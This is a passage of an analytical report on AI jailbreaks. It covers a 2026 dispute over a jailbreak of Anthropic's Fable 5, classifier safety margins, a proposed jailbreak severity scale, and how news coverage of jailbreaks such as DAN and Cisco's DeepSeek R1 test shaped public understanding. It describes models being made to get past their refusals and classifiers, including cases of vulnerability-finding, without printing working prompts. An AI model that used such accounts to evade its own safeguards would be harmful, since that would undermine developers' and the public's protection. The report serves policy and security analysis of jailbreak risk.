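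Weaker models could find the same flaws, which is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about how serious the technique was, because flaws that weaker models can find don't test Fable 5's full ability. If the same three words would also get Fable 5 to use that ability on unfamiliar code, the jailbreak was more serious than the examples suggest.

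In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposed a test of whether Amazon's technique exposed abilities unique to Mythos. Someone would use the technique on Fable 5 to attack real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The attacker would not know where to look, and the result would be compared with attempts using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

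### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

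Officials had information from sources other than Jassy. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises a Semafor story, according to which the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised it.

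Anthropic's account is very different. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection. Then, at 1 pm on 12 June, officials called and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

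Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, which call logs and emails could probably settle. They also disagree about what to measure. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and found it ordinary. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat, because none of them surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, since bypassing its safeguards would not give access to a model at Mythos's level.

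That is a reasonable ground for caution, especially since Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. But the argument depended on the bypass being able to reach those abilities, and the government published no evidence that it could. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

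Britain's AI Security Institute had found a more worrying weakness before this. Citing Anthropic's own documentation, the Washington think tank CNAS reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably judged this one too limited to count.

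### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation of why the Amazon jailbreak was minor depends on what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that are probably fine. A jailbreak may therefore get past them without coming close to producing anything clearly harmful.

Anthropic therefore distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a probably harmless request past the classifier, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

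The idea makes sense, and it explains how a safeguard can fail without anybody being in danger. It also makes failures hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic decides where the cliff is. In early July Anthropic published more detail, sorting cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other available models cannot easily find | Block |
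| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Block many, as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing flaws someone has already identified | Allow |

Finding a flaw can therefore be high-risk or low-risk, depending on how hard the flaw is for other models to find. A classifier given only "fix this code" and a long file cannot reliably tell which kind of flaw the file contains. This is the practical difficulty behind Moussouris's claim that the problem could not be fixed.

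Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She had been wrong that nobody could block the technique, at least in the form Amazon used, but she was right that blocking it interferes with defenders' work.

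The new classifier probably didn't make anyone much safer. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. The classifier would matter more if the technique also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Its main use may have been to give both sides something to point to when ending the dispute.

Anthropic has since loosened the rule. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the new model will find vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which is close to the behaviour at issue in June. The card also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wider margin in other respects.

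### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Politico reported on 18 June that the deal under discussion included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, appeared in early July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four axes.

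| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

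Raters first score capability gain, also called uplift. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise, raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point multiplies the danger by roughly the same factor, k:

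danger ∝ k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

This is only one way to read the draft, in which Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but it explains the special rule for zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should add no danger, but if the scores were added, it would still get points for being easy and well known.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of undefended systems. The same output today would gain an attacker nothing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

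The rating of Amazon's technique depends heavily on that first score. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If a rater gave it even one point for capability gain, the other axes would count, and a three-word request that newspapers had printed would score very high on ease and discoverability. With the scale, both sides would have seen in June that they were arguing about capability gain, though the argument would not have ended.

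### Objections to the scale

Anthropic has an interest in the result, since a low rating could keep its next model on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this arrangement to software vendors running their own system for rating vulnerabilities. It favors having a group such as OWASP run the system, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System covers more than jailbreaks, though it discloses that its writer is a founding member of that project. The floor rule gives some protection against a company quietly lowering a rating, but not against a company scoring the axes leniently in the first place.

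CNAS wants the government to do the rating. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes of their own. One of these, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks by an agent. This would be more independent of Anthropic, but the NSA reviewed Fable 5 in June, and the public still doesn't know how it reached its verdict. Whoever does the rating would need to publish the score on each axis and the models used for comparison, but could keep the prompt secret.

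A single severity level can also hide important differences between jailbreaks. If scores are added together, a powerful technique known to one researcher may get the same total as a weak one that anyone can find, although they call for different responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes a similar point about attack success rates, and recommends reporting compliance, harm and cost separately. Resilient Cyber adds that the draft ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

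The writer's warning comes from experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first, even though the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The federal cybersecurity agency has replaced that approach. Governments could easily misuse the jailbreak scale in the same way if they treat a CJS level as an automatic trigger for action.

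The scale covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon has no rating. Anthropic had reason to start with cyberattacks, because raters can compare a model with scanners and other existing tools, and the June order concerned hacking. But the same rules wouldn't always work for other harms. A prompt that gets a model to undress a woman in a photograph might score zero for capability gain because other software can already do that, even though the harm to her would be just as great.

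Another drawback of measuring gain against existing tools is that the same jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve. The lower score is right as a measure of how much one company has added to the danger, but less reassuring as a measure of the danger itself. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that testers could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood their attacks. If raters counted jailbroken rivals as existing tools, one developer's poor safeguards would lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of other developers' models.

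The discoverability axis bears most directly on hobbyists. A jailbreak reported only to the developer scores zero for discoverability, but the same jailbreak posted on Reddit gets the maximum score. The forums' habit of sharing everything therefore raises the severity of the jailbreaks they find, provided those jailbreaks give attackers some gain.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating, which is accurate in one sense, because more people can then use the prompt. But a company could blame the person who published it for the high rating, even though the weakness already existed. Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, so a hobbyist who wants the flaw fixed quickly has a reason to publish, while one who fears another shutdown has a reason to keep quiet. Giving one rating to the private report and another after publication would at least separate the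 severity of the flaw from the effect of publishing it.

Publishing can also lower a rating, depending on what is published. A public jailbreak is easier to obtain, but defenders can patch a public software flaw and scanners can detect it, as with Log4Shell.

### Reports and revisions since July

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its announcements describe no rewards, whereas its earlier bounty offered them for universal jailbreaks. The new programme invites potential jailbreaks in general, not only universal ones. The broader scope seems sensible after June, when a jailbreak the company considered narrow led to its best models going offline.

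The severity scale's vocabulary has begun to spread. In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. "Critical" appears to refer to the top level of the scale, so there could still be any number of jailbreaks at lower levels. A count for each level would be more informative.

Academic researchers are working on finer measures of severity. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades the code a model produces on a four-level scale, according to what it would let someone do. Code at the lowest level only proves that a flaw exists, for example by crashing a program, and it would take an expert to turn it into an attack. Code at higher levels leaves less work for the attacker. Raters could use a scale like this to judge capability gain. It would have been useful for the exploit in Amazon's report, which the two sides described without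 saying how close it was to a usable weapon. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that researchers also consider how serious and how fixable a weakness is before publishing details.

The largest step came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. One company can less easily bend a shared scale in its own favour, but the scale is still written by the companies whose models it rates. Governments would give the scores more weight if outsiders assigned them.

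## What the public learns from a jailbreak

Most of the public hears about jailbreaks from the news, and few people will ever read a severity rating. The news stories are usually about a chatbot's hidden personality, a new model that someone broke within hours, or a failure rate from a security company.

### Evil twins and broken models

In early 2023 DAN gave reporters a ready-made character, which a user had written and the model was playing. The Washington Post called it ChatGPT's "evil twin", and Pero described jailbreakers as hypnotising the chatbot. Such language wrongly suggests that a truer ChatGPT was hiding behind the polite one.

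Some of the answers were also less impressive than they looked. Pero published a video of ChatGPT explaining how to build explosives, but he didn't report whether the instructions were correct. He acknowledged that the malware DAN Heavy seemed to write was nonsense, which is unsurprising because the prompt told ChatGPT to make information up instead of refusing. In Metz's example, ChatGPT refused to explain lock-picking, then explained it while playing an evil confidant. Hobbyists have taught lock-picking openly for years, so the initial refusal was arguably strange.

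Readers of Pero's article could have concluded either that ChatGPT's restrictions were too strict or that they were too weak. SessionGloomy, who wrote DAN Heavy, called jailbreaking a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". Sam Altman partly agreed. In an interview that Pero quotes, he said people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control. But S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State, compared OpenAI to a highway authority, which has to catch speeding drivers as well as post speed limits.

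Some jailbreak stories focus on how quickly a model was broken rather than on a character. VentureBeat's interview with Pliny, for example, followed a jailbreak that he posted about four hours after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o. That figure measures the time since the launch, not how much work the jailbreak took. Many people may have been trying at once, or the person who succeeded may have reused an old method. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so someone could have announced it minutes after the release without doing any new work.

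When testers do record how long they worked, the times vary widely. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's testers found none in more than 1,700 hours against its second classifiers. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline that a model "has been broken" whether the work took hours or months.

### DeepSeek's 100%

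Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 shows how a measurement becomes a headline. R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese startup, was widely covered in the news in January 2025 because it seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. On 31 January, Cisco published a security test of R1 by its own researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania.

For less than $50, the researchers tested the models on 50 harmful requests drawn at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench. For each request, a program searched for a prompt that would get a model to comply. The researchers set the models to give their most predictable answers, then used software and human checks to decide whether each jailbreak had worked.

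The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak. R1's rate was 100% because it answered all 50 requests affirmatively. The rate does not measure how often individual attempts worked or whether R1 would have answered the same requests if asked directly. It also does not measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help a criminal, since HarmBench deliberately counts useless answers as successes.

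News outlets also reported scores for several rival models. The last column converts each percentage into a number of requests.

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 |

R1 and Llama differed by only two requests, which could easily be chance in a sample of 50, while R1 and o1-preview differed by 37, too many to be chance. The test was therefore good evidence that R1's safeguards were much weaker than those of the best models, but hardly any evidence that R1 was uniquely bad. Cisco wrote that R1 contrasted "starkly" with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance", although Llama had refused only two requests.

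Some reporters explained the test better than others. SecurityWeek described the method correctly and reported that the models other than R1 and o1 had scored between 36% and 96%. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, which makes it sound as though R1 fell for 50 well-known tricks. The 50 prompts were forbidden requests, and the program had to find the tricks.

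Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported that rival models' guardrails had blocked the malicious prompts. This was mostly true of o1-preview and Claude but mostly false of Llama and GPT-4o. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* included Llama's score but attributed what appears to be GPT-4o's score to a nonexistent model called "GPT 1.5 Pro". Futurism also led with DeepSeek's failure, then pointed out that Llama had "flunked almost as badly", so its readers had to go past the headline to learn that the problem went beyond DeepSeek.

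Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. The test could not show this, because it compared finished models rather than training methods. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into refusals. Cisco also stressed that businesses should use third-party guardrails, which it sells.

The comments under Cisco's post are a small and unrepresentative sample of how readers interpreted the result. One commenter thought that hackers had probably already exploited the data of people who switched to DeepSeek, which the test had not examined. Another concluded that R1 was the better model because it was less censored. A third noticed from the chart that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better.

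### From "jailbroken" to "unsafe"

Stories like these invite readers to make a simple argument:

1. Someone has jailbroken this model.
2. A model that people can jailbreak is unsafe.
3. Therefore, this model is unsafe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must be in one of them. The first premise is usually true, but many jailbreaks are harmless, so the reader may not learn much from it. A screenshot is particularly weak evidence because it can't show how many attempts failed first, whether the answer is correct, or even which model wrote it, as in the dispute over Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots.

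The second premise is the main problem, because "unsafe" can mean two things. It might mean only that someone can get past the model's refusals, in which case the premise is true by definition and the conclusion just repeats that someone has jailbroken the model. Or it might mean that the model is likely to help people do serious harm. The second meaning requires evidence about what the model produced, how hard it was to get and whether the same help was available elsewhere. A reader can easily accept the premise in the first sense and then believe the conclusion in the second.

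In its proposal for handling jailbreaks, CNAS treats them as unavoidable in machine learning and argues that what matters is how much risk a particular jailbreak creates.

If the second premise is right even in the strong sense, every leading model is unsafe, and a story about one jailbreak gives readers no reason to prefer a competitor's model. This view is reasonable for very capable models. SessionGloomy told Pero that the risks of jailbreaking ChatGPT were manageable and that the real danger would come with GPT-5 or a later model.

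Jailbreaks also pose more risk to some users than to others. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president quoted by Futurism, said that they become a big deal when companies put models into important, complex systems, where they increase liability and business risk. That is a good reason for a bank to be careful about R1, but it is much less relevant to someone using R1 at home to plan a holiday. A determined criminal could also download R1 and strip out its refusals, so the failure rate is a better guide to what casual users could get from the model than to what such a criminal could.

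It would be just as wrong to conclude that a model is safe because it has a low failure rate. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco report, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks that continued over several messages. Three of the results were:

| Model | Single prompts | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
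| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Amazon's Nova Lite, by contrast, had a failure rate almost 35 percentage points lower when attacks lasted several messages. Someone comparing one model's single-prompt score with another's score over several messages could therefore easily choose the wrong model. Comparisons may also need to specify each model's settings, because turning on the reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its failure rate over several messages by about 45 points. Conley and Chang concluded that a single-prompt score alone may be an insufficient basis for decisions about safety, and the same caution applies to headlines about such scores.

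### Why the stories are still useful

For all their faults, jailbreak stories are one of the few ways outsiders can check what AI companies claim, because anyone with an account can try a jailbreak. Companies decide which of their own test results to publish, and even a member of Congress may not get the rest. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some of this information, but Casar could not check them.

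A single jailbreak is also enough to refute an absolute claim. If a company promises that its chatbot will never explain how to make a bomb, one real set of instructions from the chatbot proves the company wrong, even if the person who obtained them had something to sell. Checking a weaker claim, such as that the chatbot rarely gives such instructions, requires a proper test with a known number of attempts.

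Repeated tests can show whether a company fixes its problems. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers with little skill succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Together with Cisco's result for R1, this suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards stayed weak across models, rather than being weak only in one hurried release. Headlines in early 2025 unfairly singled out DeepSeek but correctly described its safeguards as poor.

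Jailbreaks can also give early notice of misuse. In 2023 Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told Metz that they were a kind of warning about how people would use AI tools in unintended ways. She was fairly accurate, since criminals were selling access to jailbroken models within a few years.

Better reporting would keep most of these benefits. A headline that put Llama's 96% next to R1's 100% would have been about as short, and readers would have learned from it that an American company had much the same problem.

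### Has the coverage changed public opinion?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read about a jailbreak and then answered questions about their trust in AI or their support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) observes that researchers had neglected even the broader question of how people's sense of AI's risks relates to their trust in the companies and governments managing it. Claims that years of jailbreak stories have made people trust AI less or want more regulation are therefore mostly untested, and press coverage is evidence only of what people were told.

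The closest direct evidence comes from people who tried jailbreaking. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 92 people with varied backgrounds attempt it, and even inexperienced participants often succeeded. Afterwards, 33 were astonished and 53 called stronger security and regulation urgent, but only eight reported trusting the models less. This suggests that someone can want tighter rules without losing trust in the technology. However, jailbreaking a chatbot firsthand is much more vivid than reading that a stranger did it, and people who volunteer for such a study may not be typical.

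In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 815 Americans before and after they read a set of articles about AI. Most received neutral explanations, with or without human-like wording such as references to how models "think". The human-like wording made little or no difference to their views. A separate group of 97 read articles about AI's catastrophic dangers and became less confident in safety testing and less positive about AI's effect on society.

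The wording result gives reason to doubt that calling DAN an "evil twin" did much harm by itself, although the phrase is far more colourful than anything in the neutral articles. The result on dangers shows that what people read can change their views, at least for an hour, but those articles were not about jailbreaks. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, before and after the reading, which may explain some of the shift. In at least one other experiment, a negative article about AI slightly increased support for federal regulation, but that article covered subjects such as education and surveillance.

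Opinion polls can show whether attitudes changed while jailbreaks were in the news, but not why. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, a share largely unchanged from April 2025. Trust in AI's information also differs from trust in its safeguards, since a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request can still get its facts wrong.

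The Fable 5 shutdown should have been the best chance to see a jailbreak affect public opinion, because no earlier jailbreak had had such public consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one that began four days after the government's order. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points, so the surveys could detect a large change in opinion.

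Support for some kinds of regulation was already so high that jailbreak news could hardly have raised it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of Americans wanted independent experts to review the most powerful models before release. The lack of a "not sure" option probably raised that figure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost equal support among Democrats and Republicans.

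Verasight ran the survey on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.
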